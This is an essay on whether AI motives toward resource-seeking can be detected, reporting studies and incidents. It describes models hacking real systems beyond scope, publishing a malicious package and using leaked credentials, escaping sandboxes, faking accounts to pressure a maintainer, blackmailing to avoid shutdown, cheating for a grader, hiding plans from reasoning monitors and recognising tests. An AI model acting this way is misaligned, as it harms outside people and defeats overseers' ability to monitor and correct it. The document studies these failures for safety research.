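People would be less likely to attack a harmless AI, or to trust a dangerous one, if they could find out what it wanted. They can find out something in most of the parallel cases. Companies publish accounts, which auditors, journalists and unhappy employees check, although the energy company Enron published healthy-looking accounts for years before it collapsed in 2001. Governments watch one another with satellites and spies. A biologist can put a beetle in a cage with native plants to see which ones it eats, and the beetle won't change its diet because somebody is watching. Aliens are the exception, since astronomers have found no sign of any.

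People can inspect AI more closely than any of these. Researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence in what it has read, and see whether its behavior changes. They can read the reasoning it writes as it works and measure the activity inside its network. They can also rerun it from just before it did something wrong. Investigators can't rerun a company's history to test, for example, whether Enron's fraud would still have happened if one memo had been different.

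So researchers can study AI systems' motives directly, without relying on analogies to companies or weeds. Their findings could bear on several steps of the resource competition argument. Tests might show that AI systems don't seek resources, or that something reliably holds them back. Monitoring might also detect an AI preparing to seize resources, which would make the seizure less likely to succeed.

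### An AI that went looking for money

Developers use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well their models can hack. The model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during such exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

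In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Publishing required an email address, and registering one required a phone number, which cost money. So Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

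Nobody had told Mythos 5 to get money. It looked for money because money would help with its task, as the pursuit step predicts. But it sought only enough for a phone number, and it did without the money once it had a free alternative. In this respect it was more like Sharadin's gum buyer, who needs only a dollar, than an AI that can always use more.

An agent that seeks resources for a set task has no more use for them when the task is done, while one with a standing aim of acquiring resources would keep acquiring them. The question for Mythos 5 is whether it would have kept collecting credentials after it had the flag. Anthropic found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task" in any of the four incidents, and no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

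This is much more reassuring about tasks that end than about open-ended ones, because the bolt factory's AI has no standing aim of its own either, only an instruction to maximise output. An open-ended task would therefore be enough for the resource competition argument to apply, even to an AI without secret ambitions, if the AI were powerful and nothing held it back.

Smaller incidents fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Getting past a fee is a very small example of taking something the owner was willing to sell.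 Anthropic judged all these cases to have had minimal impact.

### Attacking a stranger's project

The most detailed study of what restrains a model, or fails to, concerns another incident with Mythos 5. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran capture-the-flag exercises with internet access deliberately on and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

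Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts and would have stopped had it known them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulator with no internet access.

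After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the model could state the right rule but didn't follow it while it was working. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

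The models' reasoning was often poor or missing. Depending on the model, they explicitly considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. Mythos 5 sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file is no evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

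Anthropic found a similar bias in the earlier PyPI incident. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same information from the exercise, one piece at a time and without the task. The copies were much more likely to think it came from a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

Rerunning a model can also show that its good behaviour in a single run was luck. In another of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

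### Did the tests invite the behaviour?

These models were doing exercises that required them to attack something, so they are a poor sample of AI at work. Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that its tasks, which it had mistakenly set up without an apparent solution, "pushed" the models towards more transgressive approaches. The models in Anthropic's four exercises had also been told that they were in a simulation. A model that is told to attack one target and attacks another has made a serious mistake, but it would not necessarily attack anything without being told to.

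This explains some of the incidents better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Mythos 5 needed far stronger evidence before it would stop. It also misbehaved outside hacking exercises. In tests based on software engineering and data work, it tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs.

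Tests of self-preservation raise the same difficulty. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and some models did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think Claude took the situation to be the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs usually do in such stories (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

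If that is right, the blackmail is weak evidence that the model cares about surviving, because an AI that wanted to survive would resist shutdown in dull circumstances as well as dramatic ones. But blackmail learned from science fiction harms the engineer just as much, and dramatic circumstances sometimes occur in real life.

People also give AI impossible tasks in ordinary work, because they often don't know whether a task can be done. A model that breaks rules when it gets stuck will therefore sometimes break them outside tests. It is hard to say how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found nothing as serious as the four incidents. But very few of those transcripts can have involved both an unsolvable task and a way to reach the internet, and the rest are weak evidence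 of what a model does when it has both. The nine runs out of 43 have the opposite problem, because they come from conditions that UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive". Neither figure measures how often AI breaks out of bounds in ordinary work.

Tests in more ordinary settings have produced mixed results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling transcripts. Those are failures of obedience or honesty, and a model could commit all of them without seeking resources for itself.

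### Working for the grader

If today's models have an aim beyond their instructions, the best candidate may be getting a high score. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's behavior. A model trained this way could end up pursuing what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The two aims produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

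To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

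A model that cared about its developers' wishes would break the promise less often in the first copy, where the developers value honesty. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without any safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one.

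Training a model to cheat had a similar effect in a study by Højmark and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86.

o3 is an old model by now, and nobody released these versions of it. The experiment still gives good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an aim that the developers didn't intend. Whether that aim would lead to competition for resources is less clear. A model that wants a high mark on its present task wants something small, and it could usually get it by doing the task. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could simply give such a model the reward it wants, as long as it behaves safely. In terms of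 the choice between seizing and trading, this would raise what the AI can get peacefully until it had almost nothing to gain by seizing more.

Two things could undermine this. The model might value approval only as a means to something else, such as escaping modification or gaining influence later, and the experiment can't distinguish that motive from a simple wish for marks. Its aim might also extend beyond the present task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model that cared about every mark it would ever receive could benefit from controlling the grader and the computers that run it.

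### What a clean result is worth

None of this research has found a model with a persistent goal of gathering resources for itself. That is reassuring only to the extent that the tests were likely to detect such a goal if a model had one.

Suppose that, before testing, we think there is a 30% chance that a model has such an aim. A test catches 80% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 models like this one, 30 have the aim, and the test catches 24 of them. The remaining 6 pass along with the 70 harmless ones, so the probability that a model has the aim, given that it passed, is

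6/(6 + 70) ≈ 8%.

Now suppose that many of the models with the aim recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that it catches only 20% of them. It then catches 6 and misses 24, and the probability after a clean result is

24/(24 + 70) ≈ 26%.

The second test barely changes our estimate. Ten different tests of this quality would lower the probability to about 4% if a model's chance of passing each one undetected were independent of the others. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise most of them, so we would probably learn little more from ten clean results than from one.

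If the test sometimes provokes bad behaviour in harmless models, failing it is also weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 80% of the 30 models with the aim fail, but so do 30% of the 70 harmless ones. Then 24 dangerous models and 21 harmless ones fail, so a model that fails has only a 53% chance of being dangerous.

Models' ability to recognize tests is already a practical problem. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their experiments on the incident because it too often identified its situation as a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the seven models that never attacked, mentioned more often than earlier Claude models that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers think this may explain part of its improvement. In Højmark and colleagues' study, some models treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and picked the answer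 they thought the testers wanted.

A model that misbehaves after correctly saying it is in a simulation presents the reverse problem, because it might behave better in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Their recommendation seems right, given that Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real people.

### Looking inside

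Besides watching a model's behaviour, testers can read the reasoning it writes as it works, which is the nearest thing to reading its thoughts. This has been very useful. Anthropic learned from such reasoning that its research model had noticed its target was real. But the reasoning can also mislead the reader. When one of Anthropic's AI monitors reviewed the transcript of the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

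Developers can also damage this source of evidence while trying to improve a model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated often. The researchers therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' reasoning.

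Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can sometimes reveal what a model leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs that the model was aware of the grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes where neither the task nor the model had mentioned grading. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic's interpretability methods found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

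Højmark and colleagues also cite research on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and harder ones. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned lower scores. Methods like these help researchers who already know which motive to look for, but they don't provide a full list of what a model wants.

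Investigators are better at finding a model's hidden objectives when they have more access to it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading and conceal that it was doing so. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not. Developers have the fullest access to their own models, and governments and customers usually have much less, so the people who most need to know an AI's motives may be unable to detect them even when others could.

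### From finding a fault to fixing it

If people can find a bad motive in an AI, they may be able to remove it, which they can't do with a zebra mussel. Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove a tendency towards blackmail and similar behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three fictional scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.

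The researchers got the same improvement from a set of examples about a 28th of the size. In these examples, a user had an ethical problem and the AI gave thoughtful advice, but the AI itself faced no temptation. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The advice examples are encouraging because they look so little like the tests, and a model that improves in situations it hasn't practised has probably learned something general. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests improved scores on them but didn't improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Even the better methods have limits,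 since the model trained on stories and documents still blackmailed someone in 19% of runs.

A correction that only hides a fault can leave people worse informed than before. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 models are dangerous and a test catches 24 of them. Suppose developers retrain those 24, which cures half of them and only teaches the other half to pass the test. All 100 models now pass, but 18 are still dangerous (the 6 that the test missed and the 12 that retraining failed to cure). Someone who trusted these results and repeated the earlier calculation would estimate that 8% are dangerous.

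Developers also have to be willing to correct the behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The difference in test results was an early sign of the problem, but it was small enough to be chance.

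The incidents led to changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's action in real time if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the PyPI incident, where Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Barnett and colleagues expected people to notice and correct problems at intermediate stages, as happened here.

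Detection was slow, though. Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem, and one of the four incidents happened in January but wasn't discovered until August. The seven-month delay did little harm because people could still retrain the models or switch them off. A similar delay could do great harm if a model improved so quickly that people could no longer correct it by the time they noticed the problem.

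So far, the fact that resource-seeking can be detected has made the argument about AI testable more than it has weakened it. The tests support a modest version of the pursuit step, in which models look for resources that a task requires, and they show that the restraints developers have trained into models can fail under pressure. They haven't found an AI that seeks resources for their own sake or without limit, but a model that recognised the tests might hide such an aim. The no-restraint step would look much weaker if models kept giving up on open-ended tasks when they met a legitimate obstacle, in situations they hadn't been trained for and had no reason to think were tests.
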